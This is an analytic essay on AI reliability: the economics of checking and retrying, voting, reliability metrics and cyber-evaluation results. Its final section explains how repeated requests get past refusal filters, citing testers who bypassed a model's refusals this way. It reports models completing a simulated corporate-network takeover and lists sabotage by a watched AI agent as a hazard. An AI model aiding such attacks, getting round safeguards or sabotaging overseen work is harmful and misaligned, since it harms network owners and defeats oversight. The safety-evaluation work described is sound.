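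The cost of checking can matter far more than the cost of attempts. Suppose one attempt at the unscrambling exercise costs 1 cent. A computer can check the function with unit tests for almost nothing, but if there are no tests, a programmer who earns $120 an hour has to spend five minutes reading it, which costs $10.

| Who checks | Cost per success at p = 0.01 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
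| Automatic tests | $1.00 | $0.02 | $0.01 |
| Programmer, $10 per check | $1,001 | $20.02 | $10.11 |

Training cuts the cost per function about 99-fold, whether tests or a programmer checks the code. That saves 99 cents per function with tests, which many users would not notice, and $991 with a programmer.

If a programmer could write a function in 15 minutes, at a cost of $30, checking a model's attempts by hand is worthwhile only when more than about one in three attempts succeeds. With automatic tests, a success rate of 1 in 3,000 would be enough.

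A reliable model also lets the programmer skip the check. Suppose a broken function that nobody notices costs $500 to fix. At p = 0.99, using the function unchecked costs $5.01 on average, about half the cost with a check. In this example, the cheapest option is to write the function by hand when p is below 1/3, check the model's work when p is between 1/3 and about 0.98, and use the work unchecked when p is higher.

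*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a more general model, in which a worker decides whether to delegate a task and how carefully to check it, and redoes the task after catching an error. At certain thresholds, a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI system abruptly changes the worker's best choice. Even a small gain in reliability can therefore change how people work if it crosses one of these thresholds.

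### Checks between stages

Suppose a task has ten stages and the model has an independent 1 percent chance of getting each one right. The chance that a whole run succeeds is then 1 in 10^20. If someone can check each stage and repeat it until it is right, the task takes an average of 100 attempts per stage, or 1,000 in total. If the chance per stage is 99 percent, a single run with no checks succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

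The spacing of the checks matters a lot when p is low. If checks come after every m stages, each group of m stages succeeds with probability p^m, and the whole task takes 10 / p^m stage attempts on average.

| Check after | Stage attempts at p = 0.01 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every stage | 1,000 | 20 | 10.1 |
| Every 2 stages | 100,000 | 40 | 10.2 |
| Every 5 stages | 10^11 | 320 | 10.5 |
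| The last stage only | 10^21 | 10,240 | 11.1 |

More frequent checks barely help a model that is 99 percent reliable at each stage, but a model that is only 1 percent reliable at each stage is useless without them.

Checking a stage can be harder than checking the finished task. Unit tests show whether a program works, but there may be no test for whether the design chosen hours earlier was good. A mathematician can verify that a lemma is true without knowing whether it will help prove the theorem. If a stage passes its check but its result can't lead to a solution, repeating the later stages will not help.

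The user also has to be able to return to the end of the last good stage. This is easy in software, where a program can save a copy of every file before each step, but nobody can take back an email sent to a customer.

### Failures that end the task

Some failures leave nothing to retry. An agent may delete the only copy of a database, or a customer may leave after one bad answer. Let d be the probability that a failed attempt is final. An attempt succeeds with probability p. Otherwise, the user gets another try with probability 1 − d and is then back at the start. If S is the overall chance of success with as many attempts as the user is allowed, then

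S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which gives S = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

| Chance that a failure is final, d | Overall success at p = 0.01 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 99% |

If one failure in ten is final, meaning it rules out another attempt, then retrying until the model either succeeds or fails for good raises a 1 percent success rate to only 9 percent, but raises a 50 percent rate to 91 percent. In general, if a fraction d of failures is final, retrying multiplies the odds of success by 1/d. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time can therefore match a single attempt by a model that succeeds 99 percent of the time only if at most about 1 failure in 9,800 is final.

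The same formula covers verifiers that make mistakes. If the user stops at the first accepted answer, even when it is wrong, d becomes the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If that share is 1 percent, about half the accepted answers from the 1 percent model are wrong. For its accepted answers to be as trustworthy as one unchecked answer from the 99 percent model, the verifier can accept only about 1 wrong answer in 9,800. Few test suites for ordinary software are likely to be that strict.

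### Repetition in randomized algorithms

Computer scientists have proved how repetition reduces errors in randomized algorithms, which use random numbers and may give a wrong answer on any one run. Some of these algorithms can be wrong in only one direction. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, looks for evidence that a large number is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers). If it finds evidence, the number is certainly composite. If the number is composite, each run has at most a one-in-four chance of missing the evidence, so the chance that ten runs all miss it is below one in a million.

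An algorithm of this kind can start from any success rate above zero, because a single positive result settles the question. Even with a 1 percent chance of success per run, 459 runs give 99 percent confidence, as in the unscrambling exercise with unit tests.

Other algorithms can be wrong in both directions, so no single answer is trustworthy. The user runs the algorithm many times and takes the majority answer. For a yes-or-no question that the algorithm gets right with probability p above one half, the majority of n runs is wrong with probability at most

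e^(−2n(p − 1/2)²).

When p is two thirds, 83 runs are enough for the majority to be right at least 99 percent of the time. The same bound gives about 23,000 runs when p is 51 percent. If the user could recognise a right answer, five runs would be enough to get at least one with the same probability at two thirds, and seven at 51 percent. At exactly 50 percent, the algorithm is no better than a coin flip, and taking the majority of more runs doesn't help.

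These results assume that the stated success rate holds for every input. Nobody can guarantee this for a language model, which may succeed once in a hundred attempts at one task and almost never at a similar one. A user who has seen 459 failures in a row can't tell whether to expect a success soon or give up.

### Voting without a verifier

When no verifier is available, a user can also sample many answers and pick the most common one. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes, as long as no wrong answer gets more.

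Suppose the right answer has probability p and the most common wrong answer has probability q, while all other answers are rare. The user keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. The right answer then wins with a probability of about

p^k / (p^k + q^k).

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, the right answer wins 88 percent of the time when the required lead is five votes and 98 percent when it is ten. If the two probabilities are swapped, voting makes the model less accurate. One sample is right 20 percent of the time, but the vote is right only 12 percent of the time with a lead of five and 2 percent with a lead of ten.

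Like Karan and Du's sharpening, voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the correct one. In the unscrambling exercise, the user would also have to compare the functions by running them on sample inputs, because two correct programs rarely have identical text.

Erol and colleagues tested majority voting with three and four votes on six benchmarks, using models without special training in reasoning. Voting did not lower the cost of a correct answer on any benchmark. This is unsurprising. If a model is right 60 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of three votes is right 65 percent of the time but costs three times as much, so the cost per correct answer rises from 1.7 to 4.6 times the cost of one attempt.

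However, dividing cost by success rate is an unfair way to judge voting, because it assumes that the user can recognise a failure and try again. A user who can do that doesn't need voting. The result does show that voting is a poor substitute for a cheap check.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works best when the model is already right most of the time, and it can then support very long tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution succeeded reliably only up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves.

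Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it for one move at a time. Each request included the strategy for solving the puzzle, the positions of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting positions, which went into the following request. For every move, the system sampled at least three answers and kept sampling until one led by three votes. It discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in such answers. The system completed all the moves without an error.

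Suppose the model gets each move right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree, which is the worst case for voting. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the chance of a perfect solution with s moves is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

With p = 0.999, roughly the model's success rate on a single move, a lead of three votes gives a 99.9 percent chance of completing the puzzle. Without voting, the chance would be about 1 in 10^456. If p were 0.99, a lead of three would give a 34 percent chance, and a lead of four would give 99 percent. The required lead grows very slowly with task length. At p = 0.999, a task a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four votes for the same chance of success.

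The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that a second sample is unlikely to repeat the mistake of the first. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When they kept long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independent errors would produce. Discarding those answers prevented many of these repeated errors.

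Asking for one move at a time was essential. If each answer contained several moves, two answers would count as votes for the same result only if every move matched, and the expected cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves per answer.

The experiment shows that voting can make a very reliable step almost perfect, but not that it can make a rarely successful model reliable, since the method relies on the right move being the most common answer. Every request also included the strategy, so the model only had to follow instructions. Meyerson and colleagues describe this as a test of execution, not insight, and concede that a computer program could solve the puzzle directly. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the model also had to divide the task into steps. Most work does not come divided into equal steps that each have one right answer.

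### Rare success on open problems

In one case from mathematics, a few successes among many failures were valuable. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of which remain open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures, none of which had a known solution in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them as especially interesting and difficult. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, runs the benchmark.

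A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A checking program confirms that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture and verifies every step of the logic. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models, and only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any. It solved two, for $218 and $247. It also disproved a third in the same run, but this cost $405, so the result did not count.

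They then made further attempts with the same model, with larger budgets and varied set-ups. It solved five conjectures at least once:

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

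The model scored 3 percent on the benchmark, but its success rate varied widely between problems. It was reliable on two conjectures, succeeded on three others in a third to a half of attempts, and never solved the rest. Adamczewski and Bloom completed 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved conjectures, two to five at each, and none succeeded. If each attempt had a 3 percent chance of success, all 172 would fail only about once in 200 times. More attempts may solve some of these conjectures, since two to five are too few to rule out a 1 percent success rate on any one of them.

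This also affects the estimated cost. Adamczewski and Bloom divide $300 by the 3 percent score and get an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution, which they consider modest for an important open problem. That figure applies to first attempts at the conjectures in the set, not to further attempts at one the model has already failed to solve. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved, although some of that money was spent solving the same ones again.

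A proof found in one attempt out of three settles a conjecture as firmly as one found in every attempt. The failed attempts cost money but do no other harm, and Lean can be used to check which attempt succeeded. Similarly, an attacker who can retry without being noticed needs only one success.

Using Lean shifts some of the work of checking a proof into the attempt itself, because the model has to write its proof in a form that Lean can read. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points in the plane. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A model may therefore find a valid argument and still fail the benchmark.

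Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. A success rate cannot be calculated from this total because it does not include failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom note that developers often do not disclose how many attempts they made or how much they spent.

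### When checking is slow or too expensive

Proofs written in ordinary prose need human referees. Adamczewski and Bloom contrast their benchmark with First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on questions from their own research that they have answered but not published. In its second round, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. At that rate, if 1 percent of a model's proofs were right, finding one correct proof would take at least 200 referee reports on average, so a journal would do better to refuse all of the model's proofs.

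Other results take a long time to appear. If a company needs a month to see whether a new sales plan works, 100 attempts in a row would take more than eight years. It could try several plans at once in different towns, but it would pay for all the bad ones. A patient who receives the wrong treatment may not be able to try another. In some cases, such as advice on a one-time decision, no one may ever learn whether a different answer would have been better.

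Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of checking will increasingly decide which AI work is useful. They point out that the first widely used products were for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. They argue that computing costs keep falling, while human checking is limited by expert time and by how quickly results appear. They predict a growing range of tasks that AI systems can do cheaply but that are too expensive to check, and expect competition to push companies to use the results anyway. This prediction is theoretical and depends on checking staying expensive, but tools like Lean can make some kinds of checking much cheaper.

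Catalini and colleagues also warn against using one AI system to check another, because both may miss the same mistakes. A checker that tends to miss the model's most common mistakes will accept more wrong answers than its average error rate suggests.

Even when checks are cheap, retrying adds to the cost of every request. Liu and colleagues note that many deployed systems give a single response, and that training can do the search once instead of repeating it for each user. A conjecture needs only one proof, so there is little reason to train a model to produce it reliably. Training makes more sense for a common programming task, which many users request. If each checked attempt costs 2 cents, a correct answer costs $2 on average at a 1 percent success rate and about 2 cents at 99 percent. Training that raised the success rate this much for $100,000 would pay for itself after about 50,000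 answers.

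## Whether reliability is part of capability or a separate property

Training that raises a model's success rate on a task from 1 percent to 99 percent makes the model reliable at it. Some people would call this a gain in capability. Others treat capability and reliability as separate properties and think a model can gain one without the other.

*Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues) separates reliability from capability. It calls a model reliable if it is so consistently accurate on a task that people can be confident in its output, and argues that existing benchmarks track only growing capabilities. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates them more sharply, proposing measures of reliability that are meant to be independent of how often a model succeeds.

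Engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, a definition that joins it to capability. For a model that handles one request, this probability is close to the success rate p, and for one that handles k similar requests it is close to pass^k. Under this definition, a system that can do the job but is unreliable just has a low success rate.

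In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy similarly described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. People do most of their routine work correctly nearly every time, so a system that matched them only once in a hundred attempts would not qualify.

People disagree partly because they use "reliability" in two senses. In the narrow sense, it means a high success rate per attempt. In the broad sense, it also means that performance holds up when conditions change and that people can anticipate failures. The case for treating reliability as a separate property is stronger in the broad sense.

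### Four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues surveyed how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing judge their systems. They found four recurring concerns and turned each into measures for AI agents:

- Consistency is how similar an agent's repeated attempts at a task are in their result, their steps and their cost.
- Robustness is how much of its success rate an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or users phrase a request differently.
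- Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how rarely an agent breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it does.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability to get an overall reliability score. They report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would still have a good average.

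### A perfect score for failing every time

The part of consistency that concerns results, called outcome consistency, depends only on the success rate. For one task it is

(2p − 1)².

The formula comes from the variance of a single attempt's result, p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5, at 0.25. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the quotient from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

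| Success rate p | Outcome consistency | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 1 in 10^16 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 1 in 10^8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 92.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for consistency, and so does one that always succeeds. If the failing agent also reports zero confidence every time, it gets a perfect score for predictability too.

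Rabanser and colleagues deliberately assess how stable an agent's behaviour is separately from how often it succeeds. They prefer an agent that always succeeds on the same 60 percent of tasks to one that succeeds 60 percent of the time on every task. A company that knows which tasks the first agent fails can give them to its staff, but it can't predict when the second will fail.

Outcome consistency is also hard to estimate from a few runs. With five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time will sometimes succeed or fail every time, so its average consistency score is 0.2 instead of 0. In general, an agent with a true score of C will average 0.2 + 0.8C over five runs, which makes unstable agents look more consistent than they are.

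### What improved over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The benchmarks were GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24.

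Rabanser and colleagues had each model attempt each task five times, then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and changed data formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

| Dimension | What they measured | Result over 24 months |
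|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome across five runs | Low for all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Tool failures and changed formats | Near the maximum for most models |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions | Modest gains in the newest models, with wide differences between models |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the average success rate | Clear improvement, especially in Claude models |
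| Predictability | Whether confidence is higher on tasks the agent gets right | Better on τ-bench, but flat or worse on GAIA |
| Safety | Broken rules in customer service | Far fewer, though errors with money remain the most common |

The high scores for handling tool failures may be due in large part to how the test works. Rabanser and colleagues inject a fault into 20 percent of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode the fault injector itself retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of recovery. If the experiments worked this way, only about one in ten injected faults, or about 2 percent of all tool calls, reached the agent.

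The consistency result also has another possible explanation. If a newer model raises its success rate on a hard task from 1 to 50 percent, its outcome consistency falls from 0.96 to 0, even though it succeeds far more often. A generation of models could therefore show no change in average consistency if it learned to solve many new tasks some of the time while becoming dependable on older tasks.

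The test settings may also have put newer models at a disadvantage. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, which removes most of the randomness in sampling, but they could not do this for reasoning models, which are mostly the newer ones. On GAIA, agents also browse the live web, where pages can change between runs.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run. Smaller models may also score well on consistency because they fail some tasks on every run.

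A model can be more consistent than another and still solve fewer tasks reliably. Suppose a small model always solves 20 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 80, so its outcome consistency is 1. A larger model always solves 60, solves 30 half the time and always fails 10, so its outcome consistency is 0.7. The larger model's pass^5, the chance of solving a task on all five attempts, is 61 percent, compared with 20 percent for the small model. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about GAIA, where some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed them every time.

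### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately from capability against the objection that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. They agree that a model with 100 percent accuracy is always consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty, but say that current models are far from that accuracy on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks. They add that two models with the same accuracy can fail differently, one always on the same tasks and the other unpredictably.

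Their point about equal accuracy is correct, and the two models in the first section that both scored 50 percent on pass@1 are an example. But those models differ in their success rates on individual tasks, and outcome consistency is calculated entirely from those rates, so anyone with a model's Cover@τ curve could work it out. Outcome consistency therefore adds a lot of information to an average score, but none once the model's full set of success rates is known.

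Accuracy also limits how inconsistent a model can be, even when accuracy is well below 100 percent. If a model's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², the value when every task has the same success rate. This minimum is 0.04 at 60 percent accuracy, 0.64 at 90 percent and 0.96 at 99 percent.

The argument about harder benchmarks applies to a company that gives its agents harder work as they improve. It does not apply to a fixed job, such as handling an airline's refund requests, which don't get harder when researchers write a new test. Once an agent handles 99 percent of those requests correctly, its results can't vary much.

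Robustness also consists of success rates, measured with other wordings or with faulty tools. On an account of ability like Jaster's, which already counts other wordings, a model that does worse when the wording changes is less able than its original score suggests, so there is no need for a separate property.

Success rates do not capture predictability or safety. Two agents could have identical success rates on every task and wording, while only one warns users when it is likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that are both right 80 percent of the time, but one occasionally misnames a folder, while the other permanently deletes shared documents. The case for reliability as a separate property is therefore strong for predictability and safety but weak for consistency and robustness.

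### Variation from run to run

The first well-known measurements of repeated success came from τ-bench in 2024. GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, solved 61 percent of 115 retail tasks in one attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was under 25 percent. If it had a 61 percent chance of solving each task, pass^8 would be about 2 percent, and if it always solved the same 61 percent of tasks, pass^8 would be 61 percent. The result falls between these, so the model could do some tasks dependably and many others only some of the time.

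Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and had another language model play the customer at a temperature of 1, so much of the variation came from what the customer said. A high pass^k on τ-bench therefore requires robustness to different phrasings as well as consistency.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested this kind of robustness directly with two older models on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9 percent of runs with the original requests. When Gupta reworded the requests, added irrelevant details and included corrections partway through, it succeeded in 88.1 percent, so its failure rate nearly quadrupled.

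Gupta ran each task only twice in each condition, but the results suggest that models failed occasionally rather than consistently. On travel tasks, pass@1 was 87.5 percent and pass^2 was 75 percent, so three quarters of the pairs of runs succeeded twice and the rest must each have contained one success and one failure. No pair failed twice on the support or shopping tasks either. On the harder tasks that Lee studied, models failed all three attempts in 65 percent of cases. Easy tasks may therefore produce mostly occasional failures and hard tasks mostly consistent ones, and the formula for outcome consistency would treat these two patterns very differently.

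Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, examined how agents' behavior varies between runs. He ran six models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, ten times each on 19 tasks. The simulated tools always gave the same response to the same input, and the temperature was 1. Runs of the same model on the same task mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The inputs to those tools were less similar, averaging 0.69.

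Agents got 90.2 percent of runs right when the similarity of their tool order was at least 0.90, compared with 61.2 percent when it was lower. Differences in the inputs had no clear relationship with success. Many were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capital letters. Some variation between runs is therefore not a defect. However, the consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use includes the order of an agent's steps, even when every run succeeds. They acknowledge that users may want variety for open-ended or creative work and can leave step order out of the score.

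Yagubyan proposes consistent tool order across runs as an easily measured sign of reliability that needs no verifier. The evidence for this is limited. Easy tasks with one obvious procedure would produce runs that are both similar and correct, which could explain the link between consistent order and correctness. An agent that makes the same wrong calls every time would also look reliable by this measure.

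### Assisted and unattended use

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its work. A programmer can reject a coding assistant's bad suggestion before it has any effect, but a customer-service chatbot's replies reach the customer unchecked. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works without supervision.

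Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although the airline's policy did not allow this. The customer bought a full-price ticket, and the airline refused the refund. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to pay damages.

A reviewer's contribution is easy to calculate. If an agent fails with probability 1 − p and the reviewer catches a share c of the failures, the share of work that goes wrong unnoticed is

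(1 − p)(1 − c).

If an agent succeeds on 99 percent of tasks and a reviewer catches nine in ten of its failures, one error gets through per 1,000 tasks. An unattended agent would need a 99.9 percent success rate to match this. People often express such rates in nines, where 99 percent is two nines and 99.9 percent is three, so a reviewer who catches nine in ten failures adds one nine.

Many uses fall between these extremes. Karpathy told Patel that he expects an "autonomy slider" in call centres, where AI systems handle perhaps 80 percent of calls and pass the rest to people who supervise them. How well this works depends on which calls the AI system passes on.

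Suppose an agent would handle 90 calls out of 100 correctly. If it is always less confident on the calls it would get wrong, it can hand off its 20 least confident calls and get the other 80 right. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, it will get about eight of those 80 wrong. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying correct results. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Two agents with the same success rate can therefore differ greatly in how much work a company can give them, which is the best practical argument for measuring predictability separately.

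Patel speculated that the last 1 percent of a job can become its most valuable part. If a company automates the other 99 percent but still needs a trained specialist for the rest, the specialist limits how much work the company can do. Specialists' wages might rise until the last 1 percent is automated, then collapse.

### The cost of another nine

Some industries require far more reliability than any of these agent tests measure. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and it requires more severe failures to be rarer. IEC 61508, a standard for industrial control and other safety systems, also ties the allowed probability of a dangerous failure to its consequences.

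These targets are success rates, which supports the engineers' definition of reliability. But each kind of failure has its own target, so a single success rate would not be enough. Rabanser and colleagues add that the definition does not yet transfer to language-model agents. Engineers need to know what counts as a failure, what demands a system will face and under what conditions it will run, but an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, receive almost any request, and depend on websites and software that change.

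Testing alone cannot confirm that a system meets the aviation target of less than one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of operation. Aviation standards therefore also require engineers to analyse how a system could fail and to show that its software behaves predictably.

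Each extra nine in a language model's success rate also takes ten times as much testing to confirm. It takes 300 successes in a row to show that the rate is above 99 percent, 3,000 for 99.9 percent and 30,000 for 99.99 percent.

According to a summary of his 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karpathy, who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, said that self-driving took a decade partly because each additional nine of reliability takes a constant amount of effort. Going from 90 to 99 percent then takes about as much effort as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, although the second step adds only a tenth as many percentage points.

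If he is right, going from 1 to 99 percent takes about as much work as going from 99 to 99.99 percent, because both steps gain roughly two nines. A developer who has made an agent 99 percent reliable may be only halfway to a product that can work unattended. But the rule describes systems that already work in demonstrations. It may not apply when successes are rare, because most of the effort could go into finding the first successes to learn from.

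With reinforcement learning, each additional nine of reliability could take more training than the last. GRPO learns only from groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures. In groups of eight, these make up 7.7 percent of groups at a success rate of 99 percent, 0.8 percent at 99.9 percent and 0.08 percent at 99.99 percent, so each nine makes useful groups about ten times rarer. To keep the amount of training per nine constant, developers would have to become about ten times better at finding the remaining failures each time, for example by training on the requests that a deployed model gets wrong.

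### What each view implies for the step from 1 to 99 percent

In the unscrambling exercise, training raised accuracy but left outcome consistency at 0.96. The gain therefore counts as capability under the scheme that Rabanser and colleagues use, the opposite of how it would count in Kim and colleagues' terms. Engineers would say that reliability rose from 1 to 99 percent.

The consistency measure used by Rabanser and colleagues would show a large gain if training raised a model's success rate from 50 to 99 percent, but a large loss if it raised the rate from 1 to 50 percent. So people who see the step from rare success to reliable performance as only a gain in reliability cannot rely on the idea that reliability is a separate property, at least not as Rabanser and colleagues measure it.

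Reliability in the broad sense includes things the exercise does not measure, such as whether the model can tell which of its functions is broken and how well it handles other wordings. Suppose one user in ten phrases the request in a way that cuts the success rate from 99 to 50 percent. The overall success rate is then about 94 percent, and the model fails about six times as often as it did in the original test.

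## Hazardous use: when a rare success is enough

Someone who wants to cause harm may need only one success and may not mind failing 99 times first. A safety tester who dismisses rare successes as too unreliable to matter can therefore badly underestimate a model.

A rare success is enough for some kinds of harm but not others. As in ordinary work, repeated attempts can make up for low reliability only if the person can recognise a success and if failures are cheap, quick and don't prevent another attempt. The table applies these conditions to some broad kinds of hazard.

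| Kind of hazard | Can the attacker tell whether an attempt worked? | What does a failure cost? | Success rate an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for flaws in software on one's own computer | Yes, at once | Computing time | Very low |
| Sending fraudulent messages to many people | Yes, when someone pays | Little, until someone blocks the sender | Very low |
| Breaking into a monitored network | Usually | May alert the defenders | Moderate to high |
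| Making a dangerous substance in a laboratory | Often not, without expert tests | Time, materials and possibly injury | High at each step |
| Sabotage by an AI agent that staff are watching | Not always | Staff may shut the agent down | High |

Repeated attempts can also defeat safeguards. A filter that blocks 99 percent of harmful requests lets 1 percent through, so a person who keeps asking can eventually get through. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, encountered a mild case of this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its study of models whose parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cybersecurity task, and the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

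A developer that runs a model on its own servers can make retrying harder by watching for harmful requests and banning the accounts that send them. Nobody can do this with a downloaded copy, so its user can fail thousands of times without being detected. AISI found that the best downloadable models roughly matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

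### A simulated attack on a company network

One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later saved version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

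On these figures, Mythos Preview could complete the attack in April and usually completed it in May, but ten attempts per version are too few to be sure that its success rate rose. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is 7 to 65 percent for three successes in ten, and 26 to 88 percent for six. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, the newer one would get six or more of the nine about 18 percent of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had not managed, so a real improvement is likely.

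The first change, from "cannot" to "can", is also less sharp than it looks. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent has a 35 percent chance of failing ten attempts in a row, so Opus 4.6 may already have been able to complete the attack occasionally. The date when models first appear able to do so therefore depends partly on how many attempts AISI made.

How much the rise from 30 to 60 percent matters depends on how a failure affects the attacker. If the attacker can keep retrying, the rise cuts the average number of attempts per success from 3.3 to 1.7. AISI put the price of a full-length attempt with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at about $85. At that price, a success would cost an average of about $280 at a 30 percent success rate and $140 at 60 percent. Even at 1 percent, it would cost $8,500, which a well-funded attacker could afford.

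Now suppose that the defenders lock the attacker out for good after half of all failed attempts. Retrying would then raise a 1 percent success rate to only 2 percent, a 30 percent rate to 46 percent and a 60 percent rate to 75 percent, by the formula for final failures in the section on repeated attempts. This attacker could do almost nothing with a model that rarely succeeds and would gain a lot from the newer checkpoint.

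AISI's test is closer to the case where a model can retry freely. The simulated network has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms, so it can fail and try again many times within a single attempt. The seven unfinished attempts in April still completed about 18 steps on average. AISI found that performance kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, so some of these attempts may have run out of tokens. AISI says it cannot tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

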